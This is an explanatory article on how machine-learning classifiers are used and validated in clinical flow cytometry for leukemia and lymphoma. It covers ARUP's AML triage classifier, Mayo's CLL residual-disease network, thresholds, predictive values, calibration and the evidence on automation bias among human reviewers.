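# Human Review of Machine-Learning Classifications in Clinical Flow Cytometry: Quality Control, Error Audits and Auto-Verification

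## How a flow cytometry case is read, and where a classifier can enter

Flow cytometry is a laboratory method that measures cells one at a time as they stream past a laser. Hospitals and reference laboratories use it to look for leukemia and lymphoma in blood, bone marrow, lymph nodes and body fluids. A technologist analyzes the data, and a pathologist, a physician who specializes in laboratory diagnosis, checks the analysis and signs the report. Most of this work is still manual, according to *Hematopathology Practice in the Digital Era* (Pozdnyakova, 2025). Pozdnyakova reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared two automated flow assays. They count stem cells and subsets of T and B cells, and neither tests for cancer.

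Over the past decade, researchers have trained machine-learning classifiers on past cases to sort new ones into categories such as "acute leukemia" or "normal". Pozdnyakova found no published clinical use of these classifiers, but by then both ARUP Laboratories in Salt Lake City and the Mayo Clinic had described running them on live patient samples. The consequences of a classifier's mistake depend mostly on where in the reading process its answer arrives and who looks at the case afterwards.

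### From the sample to a table of numbers

ARUP is a national reference laboratory, so clients ship it most of its samples. For its leukemia and lymphoma panel, it asks for about 5 milliliters of blood or 1 milliliter of marrow within 24 hours of collection, while the cells are still alive (ARUP Laboratories, *Leukemia/Lymphoma Phenotyping Evaluation by Flow Cytometry*).

A technologist splits the sample among several tubes and adds a different mix of antibodies to each. Every antibody sticks to one protein and carries a dye that glows in its own color under the laser. Most of these proteins have names beginning with CD. A fixed set of antibodies is called a panel. *Clinical Validation of a Real-Time Machine Learning-based System* (Zuromski, Durtschi and colleagues, 2024) describes ARUP's screening panel, which has three tubes of ten colors each. The B-cell tube includes CD19, CD20 and the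 two antibody light chains, kappa and lambda. The T-cell tube includes CD3, CD4, CD7 and CD8. The myeloid tube includes markers of immature cells, such as CD34 and CD117. All three tubes include CD45, which nearly all white blood cells carry in differing amounts.

Inside the cytometer, cells pass the lasers in single file. Larger cells scatter more light forward, and cells with more internal complexity scatter more light sideways. The dyes emit their own light, which filters split into narrow bands. A detector turns each band into a voltage, which the instrument digitizes. *Machine Learning Methods in Clinical Flow Cytometry* (Spies, Rangel and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a table with one row per event (a recorded particle, usually a cell) and one column per detector. ARUP collects about 250,000 viable events per tube, and its classifier takes 13 values from each event, so one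 patient's screening panel comes to nearly ten million numbers.

The table needs cleaning before anyone reads it. The dyes overlap in color, so software separates their signals using stored values for how much each dye leaks into the other detectors. This step is called compensation. Further filters remove debris, dead cells, pairs of cells stuck together and parts of the run where the flow was unsteady.

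### Gating, add-on panels and sign-out

The technologist then gates the data, drawing boundaries around groups of events on plots of two measurements. A plot of CD45 against side scatter separates lymphocytes, monocytes, granulocytes and blasts (immature cells that build up in acute leukemia). Among the B cells, the technologist compares kappa with lambda. Each B cell makes only one of the two, and a healthy population is a mixture, but the descendants of a single cancerous B cell all make the same one. The signs of cancer are less clear in T cells. A handout for clinicians from the College of American Pathologists (2025) lists a skewed CD4 to CD8 ratio and the loss of proteins that T cells normally carry, such as CD3 and CD7.

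Much of this depends on judgment. The reader compares each population with the normal pattern and with any earlier samples from the patient, and must decide where "negative" stops and "dim" begins. The College of American Pathologists article *Is it Magic?* calls the process highly operator-dependent.

The screening panel often leaves a question open, and the laboratory then orders an add-on panel. ARUP does so when myeloid blasts exceed 15%, to identify the type of leukemia. Review and add-on work take 27 hours on average, and Zuromski and colleagues attribute part of that to the wait for a technologist to look at the first tubes. ARUP's accounts differ on who picks the extra markers. ARUP Consult's *Leukemia/Lymphoma Phenotyping Evaluation by Flow Cytometry*, a guide for physicians, bases the choice on the pathologist's interpretation, while ARUP Laboratories' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence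 To Solve Diagnostic Challenges* describes a technologist making it.

The last step is sign-out. The pathologist reviews the plots and any clinical history sent with the sample, then writes and approves an interpretation. The laboratory releases the report, which lists the markers as positive or negative, describes their intensity and, where needed, recommends further tests. The whole sequence normally takes one to two days.

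### What a normal report leaves open

A normal report means that the readers found no abnormal population among the events they collected, with the antibodies they used. The patient may still have a blood cancer. Some of these cancers show no abnormal markers, and ARUP Consult cautions against diagnosing or classifying a malignancy from flow results alone.

Chronic myeloid leukemia, for example, fills the blood with neutrophils, the most common white cells, and routine panels cannot distinguish a mature neutrophil of the leukemic clone from a healthy one. The College of American Pathologists notes the same limit for basophils, red cells and platelets, apart from one specialized test for a rare red-cell disease. A genetic test for the BCR::ABL1 fusion detects chronic myeloid leukemia much more reliably. The college also cites a comparison by Rivas and colleagues in patients with abnormal blood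 counts. Flow cytometry detected 90.1% of the blood cancers, and examining a blood smear under the microscope detected 80.3%, but the smear did better in the chronic myeloid group.

Other gaps come from the sample or the panel. Dead cells lose or distort their markers, and blood can dilute a marrow sample until few marrow cells remain. ARUP typically looks for abnormal plasma cells in marrow but not in blood from a patient without a known history, so a normal blood result from such a patient is weak evidence against myeloma.

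A classifier that works from the same events has the same blind spots, and scoring it against flow cytometry reports will not reveal them. Ordering fewer tests is also a cheaper way to reduce the number of normal cases. The college considers flow cytometry of limited use for isolated anemia, isolated low platelets and several other common findings, and suggests reviewing a smear first.

### Screening for a first diagnosis and testing for residual disease

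After treatment, the laboratory usually knows what the patient's cancer looked like and wants to find out whether any of it is left. This remnant, called measurable residual disease (MRD), can be tiny. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mayo Clinic's MRD test for chronic lymphocytic leukemia (CLL), a slow-growing B-cell cancer. The test uses a single tube and 1,000,000 events, and its lower limit for quantifying disease is a cluster of 20 abnormal cells, or 0.002%. The same fraction in one of ARUP's screening tubes would be five cells. CAP Today (2026) reports that ARUP's MRD test for myeloma, launched in July 2026, can detect an even smaller fraction, 14 cancer cells among 5 million.

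The two kinds of testing also differ in how often the result is positive. In Mayo's validation, 129 of 240 consecutive samples contained residual CLL. ARUP found acute myeloid leukemia in 113 (about 3.3%) of the 3,464 screening samples it ran in the last five months of 2022. Accuracy measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in the other.

### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 cases, of which 100 have disease according to the reference label. The reference label is the diagnosis against which the laboratory checks the classifier, and it usually comes from the final report. The counts in this example are invented.

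| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Classifier negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier calls positive: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it calls negative: 855 of 900, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that are right: 90 of 135, or 67%.
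- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative calls that are right: 855 of 865, or 98.8%.

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", as Spies and colleagues point out. The ten diseased cases in the bottom row are machine false negatives.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table, so they need not change when disease becomes more common, but the predictive values do change. If 500 of 1,000 cases have disease, the same classifier will miss 50 of them and correctly clear 475 of the other 500, and its NPV drops to 90.5%.

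Conversely, a high NPV is easy to get when disease is rare. A program that called all of those 3,464 ARUP samples negative for acute myeloid leukemia would have an NPV of 96.7% and find no leukemia. Anyone who proposes leaving negative cases unread should report the number of missed cancers as well as the NPV.

### Where a classifier can enter

The College of American Pathologists lists possible uses for such software, from flagging samples to rendering a diagnosis. *Recommendations for using artificial intelligence in clinical flow cytometry* (Ng, Simonson and colleagues, 2024) separates low-risk uses from high-risk ones. One workable way to rank the uses is by how much the classifier decides without a person. Several are forms of pre-screening, in which the classifier scores a case before human review and the score changes the order, depth or route of that review.

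**Reordering the queue.** ARUP's deployed classifier scores cases for acute myeloid leukemia, and the likely ones appear at the top of the pathologist's list with an urgent flag. The pathologist still reads every case in full. If the classifier misses a leukemia, the case stays in the ordinary queue, as it would have before.

**Suggesting add-on panels.** Simonson, Lee and Wu (2022), in *Potential for Process Improvement of Clinical Flow Cytometry*, trained a classifier to predict when their laboratory would order the extra panel that distinguishes CLL from mantle cell lymphoma, another B-cell cancer. They ran it on 376 consecutive live cases in 2020, with an automatic email for each positive. Sensitivity was 78% and PPV 51%. With the 17 false positives they report, these percentages imply 18 correct alerts and 5 missed orders.

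The PPV was only 51%, but 14 of the 17 false alarms concerned patients with an earlier diagnosis, information that was not available to the classifier. It was trained only on each patient's first case. The study was observational, so the emails did not affect the patients' testing. If the emails had triggered orders, a false alarm would have used some antibodies and a little of the sample, and the technologist would have placed any missed order later, as usual.

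**Pre-labeling cells for correction.** The classifier does a first pass of the gating. Mayo's neural network assigns each event in the CLL test to a cell type, and the technologist then corrects the labels. Average analysis time fell from 10.5 minutes to 4.2. A reviewer can inspect the few events that the network labels as cancer, but Seheult and colleagues acknowledge that a cancer cell mislabeled as normal is extremely hard to find among millions of events.

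**Checking finished reports.** A classifier can also score cases after the pathologist has signed them, so that someone can re-read those where the score and report disagree. The aim is to find reported misses, which are cases with disease detectable in the data but none recorded in the released report. ARUP already compares its classifier's calls with finished reports on a dashboard, but it does so to monitor the classifier. Mayo re-reads 84 finished negative cases every six months, but it picks them at random. On harm alone, this use would belong near the bottom of the ladder because it doesn't remove a human reader from any case. It ranks higher on autonomy because the classifier determines which finished cases someone re-reads.

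**Skipping the technologist.** ARUP Laboratories plans to send cases that its software predicts to be normal straight to the pathologist, who would be the only person to look at the plots. Brendan O'Fallon, ARUP's director of bioinformatics, expects the software to identify at least half of the normal cases with a "super low risk" of error. ARUP's account gives no figure for that risk.

At the highest level of automation, software releases the result under preset rules and no person checks it. This is the usual meaning of auto-verification, and *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* uses the term this way for routine blood counts. According to Nicholas Spies, a medical director at ARUP, every process in which ARUP has deployed a model still includes a pathologist's review.

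"Autoverification" also has a much narrower use. Zuromski and colleagues record that ARUP's flow cytometry laboratory introduced "autoverification" on April 4, 2024. This removed a technologist's step between the pathologist's sign-out and the posting of the result in the laboratory's computer system. A pathologist had already read and signed each of those cases, so the change automated only the filing of reports.

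## How the classifier scores a case, and what the threshold decides

ARUP's classifier for acute myeloid leukemia (AML) gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and a case that scores above 0.9 gets the urgent flag. ARUP set that threshold after training the model. Training determines how well the scores separate AML from everything else, and the threshold then determines how the remaining mistakes divide into missed leukemias and false alarms.

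### From ten million numbers to one score

One case has too many measurements for most classifiers to use directly, so ARUP's software first summarizes them with self-organizing maps. A self-organizing map is a grid that places similar cells close together. ARUP's is 32 by 32, and each of its 1,024 squares holds a prototype, a set of 13 values that describes one kind of event. Training doesn't require anyone to label events as T cells or blasts. The software takes an event, finds the closest prototype, and shifts that prototype and its neighbors slightly toward the event. After many rounds, neighboring squares hold similar prototypes, and each common cell type has its own region.

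Zuromski and colleagues trained a separate map for each of the three tubes. They used only samples without clinically significant findings, because this seemed to improve the final predictions.

To score a new case, the software assigns every event in a tube to a square on a 32 by 32 grid, then averages over all the events. The resulting grid for each tube shows, in effect, the share of events on each square. Leukemia appears as high values on squares that would be nearly empty in a healthy sample.

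The three grids together have 3,072 values, or features. To find the useful ones, ARUP ran the training 12 times on different portions of its training cases and kept the 396 features that helped in at least 8 runs.

The last step uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of comparisons, such as whether the share of events on a given square exceeds a cutoff. A single tree tends to fit its training cases too closely and then does badly on new ones, as Spies and colleagues explain. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it, and their combined output is the score. Spies and colleagues, who include several of the model's developers, find that boosted trees usually perform about as well as neural networks on tables like this one and need less tuning.

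The averaging suits AML because the abnormal cells are usually plentiful. At the 15% threshold for ARUP's add-on panel, a tube holds about 37,500 blasts. The design is a poor fit for residual disease because twenty abnormal cells in the same tube would change the grid by less than one part in 10,000, which the trees could hardly distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Labels from reports and a split by date

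To train the trees, ARUP needed thousands of cases with known answers, but it stores its reports as free text. A pathologist labeled about 6,000 reports by hand, and ARUP trained a text classifier on them to label the rest. It later switched to a language model fine-tuned on about 25,000 reports, and used it to label the validation cases. On 1,836 test reports, the language model reached an F1 score of 0.93 for AML. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV, with a maximum of 1. Residents, fellows and medical directors check the labels, but some errors get through and distort the trees' measured accuracy.

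ARUP then divided the cases by date.

| Set | Dates | Cases | Cases with AML | Use |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Training | February 2021 to May 2022 | 13,566 | 470 | Fit the model |
| Test | June and July 2022 | 1,349 | 49 | Choose the threshold |
| Validation | August to December 2022 | 3,464 | 113 | Measure accuracy |

Developers more often split their cases at random. With a random split, ARUP would have tested the classifier on samples from the same weeks, reagent lots and instrument settings as the training samples. But a laboratory always runs a classifier on samples that arrive after the training samples, and reagent lots and instrument settings change over time. Keeping the cases used to set the threshold separate from the validation cases also matters, because a threshold that performs well on one set of cases partly reflects the quirks of that set.

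The paper's data run from February 2021 to May 2024 and include a period of live use in which sensitivity was lower. They show how the classifier performed more than two years ago.

### Labeling every event instead

The Mayo Clinic's test for residual CLL has to find a few dozen cells in a million, so its neural network classifies events one at a time (Salama, Otteson et al., 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Diagnostic Flow Cytometry Workflow*). The network takes 13 values for each event, passes them through three layers of 64, 128 and 64 units, and assigns the event to one of 14 classes, which include CLL cells, normal B cells, T cells and debris. Software then counts the events in the CLL class and calls the case positive if there are at least 20, the test's lower limit for quantifying disease.

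With a cutoff that low, even a small error rate on normal cells can produce a false positive. If the network mislabeled only 0.1% of a million normal events as CLL, it would report 1,000 cancer cells in a healthy patient. Mayo's first network made a smaller error. In cases with fewer than 1,000 CLL events, it overcounted by about 74 events, which was still enough to push a disease-free sample over the cutoff. Mayo therefore trained a second network on 138 low-count cases and applied it whenever the first one found fewer than 1,000 CLL events. In this low range, the correlation with the expert's counts rose from 0.70 to 0.96.

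The second network was trained on fewer kinds of CLL, and this caused a new error. Salama and colleagues diluted cancer cells from nine patients into normal samples. One patient's cells had unusually bright CD20. The first network detected them at low levels, but the second labeled them normal, so the combined system missed the disease.

ARUP split its data by date, but Salama and colleagues split theirs by event, randomly assigning 80% of some 257 million events to training and the rest to validation and testing. The training and test events therefore came from the same 202 patients, so the network's 99.3% sensitivity for CLL events is weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients. In a fairer test on 34 separate samples, the system classified 33 correctly and gave one false positive, but with so few samples its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 85%.

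### Newer designs

FlowARC, a 2026 system from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, combines event-level and case-level scoring to find B-lymphoblastic leukemia. It gives each B cell a probability of being leukemic, keeps the 7,500 highest-scoring cells and classifies the sample from those alone. This removes most normal cells before the final decision, so they cannot obscure a small leukemic population. On patient samples, FlowARC had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 98.7%. About two-thirds of the samples in the study contained leukemia, a much higher share than a screening laboratory would see.

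Other groups have used simpler models. Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multi-Instance Learning Enables Early Prediction of Key Molecular Alterations*, built a model to predict which patients with AML carry certain mutations, because genetic results can take weeks. They labeled each cell with its patient's mutation status and trained one decision tree per tube to score single cells. A patient's score is the average over the cells and tubes. They tested the model on 161 patients whose data had not been used to develop it. For mutations in the gene NPM1, a randomly chosen patient with the mutation scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 90% of the time. For a type of FLT3 mutation, the figure was 82%. A clinician can follow the branches of each tree on ordinary two-marker plots, which is much harder with ARUP's 396 features.

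Both of these systems need a fixed panel. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of acute myeloid leukemia and remission states*, worked with a Shanghai hospital where the antibodies and dyes varied from patient to patient. They summarized each combination of marker and dye with five statistics, including its mean and spread, and trained several standard classifiers on the results. The best two classified 56 of 59 test patients correctly (94.9%). The study had only 194 patients, 30% of them with active AML, compared with about 3% of ARUP's screening samples.

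### Choosing the threshold

With a lower threshold, the classifier detects more disease but also raises more false alarms. The right setting depends on what happens to a case after the classifier scores it.

ARUP used the June and July 2022 cases to choose a threshold of 0.9, explicitly favoring precision (PPV) and specificity. At that threshold, the classifier flagged 40 of 49 leukemias and raised one false alarm. These priorities make sense for reordering a queue because a missed leukemia still reaches a pathologist in its ordinary turn, while a false alarm moves a case ahead of patients who may be sicker. Pathologists may also stop paying attention to a flag that is often wrong.

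Mayo prioritized sensitivity and NPV for its CLL test, because a technologist can correct false positives far more easily than find missed cancer cells. In 874 live cases, Seheult and colleagues compared the network's calls with the results after a technologist corrected them. The network alone had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 59%, so it called about four in ten disease-free cases positive. It missed 13 positive cases. In one of them, a typical CLL, it had correctly labeled 17 cancer cells, three short of the cutoff.

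Legrand and colleagues tuned their threshold with a formula that weights precision twice as heavily as recall (sensitivity). Even so, only 68% of their positive calls for the FLT3 mutation were right, which is low for a result that might influence the choice of drug. The Munich company hema.to made the opposite choice in *Detecting small malignant B-cell populations using machine learning*, optimizing a lymphoma screening model to miss few cases. The model finds abnormal populations as small as 3% of cells, which is sensitive for a first diagnosis, but Mayo's residual-disease test can quantify populations 1,500 times smaller (0.002%).

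To release normal cases unread, a laboratory would need a second threshold much lower than ARUP's 0.9 and would release only the cases below it. A case scoring 0.85 falls below 0.9, but nobody would want to release it unread. ARUP's repeatability study, which ran eight samples several times each, suggests that a lower threshold could catch some of the missed leukemias. One sample was an AML that the classifier misses. Its score stayed well below 0.9 in every run but was always higher than the scores of the true negatives. One sample is not enough to tell how many of the other missed leukemias have the same pattern, or how many normal cases would need human review under a lower threshold.

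### An NPV of 99.2% with 26 missed leukemias

Zuromski and colleagues report a sensitivity of 76.99%, a precision of 92.55% and a specificity of 99.79% in validation. With 113 leukemias among 3,464 cases, the only counts that match these percentages are 87 true positives, 26 false negatives, 7 false positives and 3,344 true negatives.

| | AML | No AML | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score above 0.9 | 87 | 7 | 94 |
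| Score of 0.9 or below | 26 | 3,344 | 3,370 |
| Total | 113 | 3,351 | 3,464 |

The NPV is 3,344 divided by 3,370, or 99.2%, but the classifier missed 26 of 113 leukemias, or 23%. Because it was tested on only 113 leukemias, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is wide, from about 68% to 84%.

The two results are compatible because AML is rare in these samples. If *p* is the share of cases with disease, then

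NPV = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*].

When *p* is small, even poor sensitivity barely lowers the NPV. AML was present in 3.3% of all cases and in 0.8% of those the classifier called negative. A negative call therefore meant about a quarter of the original risk, which is useful, but the NPV was only 2.5 points higher than the 96.7% that calling every sample negative would give.

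Comparing ARUP's figures with Mayo's makes the problem plainer.

| | ARUP, AML classifier | Mayo, CLL network alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cases with disease | 3.3% | about half |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 97% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 59% |
| PPV | 93% | 73% |
| NPV | 99.2% | 95% |

ARUP's classifier looks safer than Mayo's network when they are ranked by NPV, although it missed 23% of the disease and Mayo's missed 3%. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, since ARUP's classifier was right in 99.0% of cases. *Putting the I in AML*, a 2026 review, mentions another AML classifier that was 98.15% accurate across several institutions. Readers can't estimate from that figure how many leukemias the classifier missed without knowing what share of cases had AML.

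ARUP has never proposed releasing negative cases unread. If it had released all 3,370 cases the classifier called negative, 26 patients with AML would have received reports that did not mention it over five months, or about 62 a year at the same rate. Some of the misses came from samples that were diluted with blood, clotted or short of cells. Sensitivity rose to 80.8% when ARUP excluded poor samples, which implies that 6 of the 26 misses were in such samples. A check on sample quality would therefore have prevented fewer than a quarter of the misses.

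A more basic objection to using this NPV to justify release is that it measures only the absence of AML. The 3,370 negative cases could include CLL, other lymphomas, myeloma and lymphoblastic leukemia, and a negative score would be correct for all of them. To release a case as normal, a laboratory would need a classifier trained and tested on everything the panel can detect. It would also need to report the share of cases missed for each disease, because good results for common cancers could hide a poor result for a rare one.

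### Whether a score is a probability

A classifier can rank cases well even if its scores are wrong as probabilities. It is calibrated if its scores match how often cases have the disease, so that 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 have it. ARUP's queue does not need calibrated scores, because sorting uses only their order. Zuromski and colleagues do not report how often cases with a given score turned out to be AML.

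Calibration would matter a great deal if the laboratory released cases unread, because it would have to estimate in advance how many cancers it would miss. With calibrated scores, it could get that estimate by adding up the scores of the cases to be released. For 1,000 cases with an average score of 0.002, it should expect two to have disease.

The best-known evidence on calibration in clinical flow cytometry is a short abstract in *Blood*, *Real-World Demonstration of AI to Clinical Cytometry* (Miermans, Lüling and colleagues, 2023). Most of the researchers worked for hema.to, the company that developed the neural networks on about 100,000 cases from several centers. Laboratories in Dordrecht and Hamburg had used the software on more than a thousand routine cases. The researchers compared the model's confidence in its predicted disease subtype with how often the expert's final judgment agreed.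 Confidence and agreement rose together, with an R² of 0.94, and the researchers concluded that the model was neither overconfident nor underconfident.

This is encouraging, but it falls well short of what release would require. R² usually measures how closely points follow a line, even if the line is in the wrong place. If a model gave confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and was right 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, R² would be 1 even though every confidence was ten percentage points too high. According to the abstract, confidence roughly equaled accuracy on average, but the figures at each level of confidence are not given there. The experts could also see the model's recommendation before making their final judgment, which may have raised their agreement with it.

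The evidence is weakest for the cases a laboratory would most want to release. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 "very confident normal" calls are wrong, the laboratory would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. About a thousand routine cases would be too few, even if the model had been very confident about every one.

Calibration also depends on how common the disease is. About 53% of the cases behind hema.to's model were malignant. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on such a mixture and then moves to a clinic where only 10% of samples are malignant. If the diseases look the same in both places, a score of 0.9 corresponds to about a 47% probability of malignancy. The laboratory can correct for this, but only if it knows its own rate of disease.

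hema.to's later work has gone in another direction. hema.to's *One model across laboratories, panels and countries* (2026) tested a newer model on 7,039 samples from three laboratories in Germany and Costa Rica, without retraining it for each site. The model's counts closely matched the reference counts for eight of nine cell populations and did less well for monocytes. The study concerns cell counts, not confidence in a diagnosis, and hema.to labels the model for research use only.

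*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowXAI, a system that uses a committee of rule-based classifiers and rates each diagnosis by how far they agree. A unanimous result counts as "confident", a near-unanimous one as "probable" and the rest as "challenging". The researchers tested the system on 19,493 blood samples, repeatedly splitting them at random into training and test sets. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than chance. The median coefficient was 90% for confident diagnoses, 77% for probable ones and 60% for challenging ones.

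The ratings put cases in a sensible order, and in most runs between 52% and 73% of the test samples fell into the confident group. But Thrun and colleagues use the underlying score only to rank cases, so "confident" does not correspond to any stated risk of a missed lymphoma.

A laboratory could still use ratings like these to divide its caseload. *Research advances in the adjunctive diagnosis of acute myeloid leukemia*, a 2025 review, cites a study by Bellos and colleagues of more than 36,000 patients in which a classifier reached 99.9% accuracy in 82% of cases. A laboratory that adopted such a system would need people to read the other 18%, presumably the harder cases. It would also need to know how many of the errors in the 82% were missed cancers, which cannot be determined from the accuracy figure.

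Mayo's network does not yet measure its own uncertainty. Seheult and colleagues propose adding such a measure, for example by training several networks and checking where their outputs differ. Experts would then closely review the high-uncertainty cases, and the network would handle typical cases on its own.

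## What happens when a person reviews the machine's answer

At ARUP and the Mayo Clinic, a person still reads every case the software scores. Mayo has shown that correcting its network's labels takes much less time than gating by hand. It is much harder to tell how often reviewers accept the software's wrong answers, and nearly all the experiments on this question come from radiology and other branches of pathology.

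### No measurable gain in speed at ARUP

ARUP's urgent flag affects how soon a pathologist opens a case, so any benefit should show up in turnaround time. Zuromski and colleagues examined AML cases from June 12, 2023, when the classifier went live, to May 1, 2024. Because staffing, weather and broken instruments slow the whole laboratory in some weeks, they compared the AML cases the classifier had flagged with those it had missed, week by week. The difference in turnaround time between the two groups showed no significant trend.

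Looking for a trend is odd here, because if the flag had saved three hours per case from the first day, the gap would have stayed constant and the test would not have detected it. The missed cases are also a poor comparison group. Many had few living cells or a blast count close to the 15% cutoff, and such cases may take longer with or without a flag.

ARUP was changing other parts of its workflow at the same time. It moved to an all-digital system on January 2, 2024, added a priority queue for critical cases on March 29, and removed the technologist's filing step after sign-out on April 4. Zuromski and colleagues think these changes probably helped hide any effect of the classifier. The time until a case was ready for the pathologist trended downward but varied widely. Showing the flag in some weeks and hiding it in others would make the classifier's effect easier to measure, but few pathologists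 would want a warning of acute leukemia to be withheld.

Ordering the add-on panel as soon as the first tubes have run, without waiting for a technologist's review, would probably save more time. ARUP Laboratories was still working on this in 2026. The 2020 trial by Simonson, Lee and Wu, in *Potential for Process Improvement of Clinical Flow Cytometry*, could not measure the time saved by predicting the need for add-on panels, because its automatic emails did not trigger orders.

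### From ten minutes to four at Mayo

Mayo's evidence on time is much stronger. For one month, five technologists timed themselves on 161 consecutive CLL cases, from opening the network's labels to finalizing the classification. The fall from 10.5 minutes to 4.2 is based on these timings. Seheult and colleagues report that individual cases took between 1.0 and 10.5 minutes with the network's labels, while the slowest manual case took 27.5. At about 1,500 cases a year, this saves 158 hours, or roughly four weeks of one technologist's work.

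The study compared different cases before and after the system went live, using self-recorded times, so the exact saving is somewhat uncertain. But the saving is large and it lasted, with an average time of 3.9 minutes when the system went live and 4.2 minutes a year later.

A newer Mayo system cut manual analysis time much further, from 9.0 minutes to 0.9, in a test on 227 research specimens (Chiu, Seheult and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-enhancement of flow cytometry data*). The software groups similar events, scores how far they differ from normal samples, and discards most of the ordinary ones before anyone opens the file. This reduced the files to 15% of their original events, and the results still agreed closely with conventional review (R² = 0.98).

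In Mayo's deployed system, a cancer cell that the network has mislabeled is still in the file, so a reviewer could catch it, even if it is hard to find. If the newer software discards that cell by mistake, the reviewer will not see it without going back to the original data. Chiu and colleagues report that their method kept the rare cancer cells in low-level cases, so this may seldom happen, but preventing it would depend on the software's sampling method rather than on the reviewer.

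### What the reviewers corrected

Before using the network on patients, Mayo compared it with manual reading in 240 consecutive samples. The reference label for each sample was a technologist's manual analysis, checked by a member of the development team. The network alone had an accuracy of 90.4% and a negative predictive value of 94.0%. When a person reviewed and corrected its labels, accuracy rose to 97.5% and sensitivity was 100%.

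Only one set of counts fits the network's two percentages, so it is possible to work out what the review changed.

| | Network alone | Network with human review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 217 | 234 |
| Missed residual disease | 6 | 0 |
| False positives | 17 | 6 |
| NPV | 94.0% | 100% |

Reviewers recovered all six cases the network missed. The study had only 129 positive samples, so a perfect result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 97%, but it is good evidence that the review step works. The people who set the reference label had gated the data manually, so they were not simply agreeing with the network.

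The study can't show whether the network made Mayo's readers more accurate, because it treated every manual reading as correct. The six remaining false positives might be real errors or traces of disease that the manual readers missed.

In a patient with mantle cell lymphoma, an expert identified 418,567 abnormal events, and the network had labeled 400,080 of them as normal B cells. Its developers had trained it on CLL, whose cells look different. The reviewer corrected the labels, and a genetic test found the rearrangement typical of mantle cell lymphoma in about 77% of the cell nuclei.

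This case strongly supports keeping a reader, since the software had failed on a large and obvious cancer. It is weaker evidence that readers catch small errors, because a mislabeled population of 400,000 events fills a visible region of the plot, while a sample at the test's lower limit may have only 20 cancer cells.

The count of 13 positive cases that the network missed in live use is similarly limited, because it includes only misses that a technologist caught. Mayo's comparison used the technologist's corrected result as the reference label, so a positive case that both the network and the technologist missed would have counted as a true negative. The network's live sensitivity of 97% is therefore likely to be somewhat too high. Mayo re-reads randomly chosen negative cases partly to find these shared misses.

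### When readers follow a wrong answer

A second check works best when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a classifier misses 5 of every 100 diseased cases, and a reader working alone would also miss 5 of every 100. If their errors are unrelated, the reader will overlook 5% of the classifier's misses, and together they will miss 1 diseased case in 400. But if a negative score makes the reader less watchful, so that the reader overlooks 20% of the classifier's misses, together they will miss 1 in 100, four times as many.

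A reviewer and a machine sometimes make the same error because the case is difficult for both. They can also make the same error because people tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. A related effect is anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts toward a number they have just seen.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working detector that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it correctly placed the tumor cell percentage above or below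 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

In 38 of the 560 assisted readings (7%), a participant who had been right without the AI switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, the AI's advice led a participant to correct a wrong answer.

The 7% is a share of all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must have been higher among the readings the AI got wrong. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and people's estimates vary from day to day, so some of those 38 answers might have changed anyway.

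The AI improved the estimates on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But participants gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate, and the two weights became nearly equal when they had only ten seconds per image. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it raised the mean error in those readings from 19.4 percentage points to 27.8. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

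An AI can also cause pathologists to miss some cancers even as it reduces the total number they miss. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to read 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without an AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Across 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, the pathologists missed 35 cancers with the AI's help and about 54 without it, as calculated from their sensitivity. But they had correctly diagnosed five of those 35 when reading the same slides without the AI.

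The software had given its wrong predictions on these slides low confidence scores, which the pathologists could see. Some of the less experienced pathologists followed the predictions anyway and called invasive cancers low-grade or normal. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to rely on an uncertainty score to alert the reader. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues recommend teaching pathologists how to use the scores.

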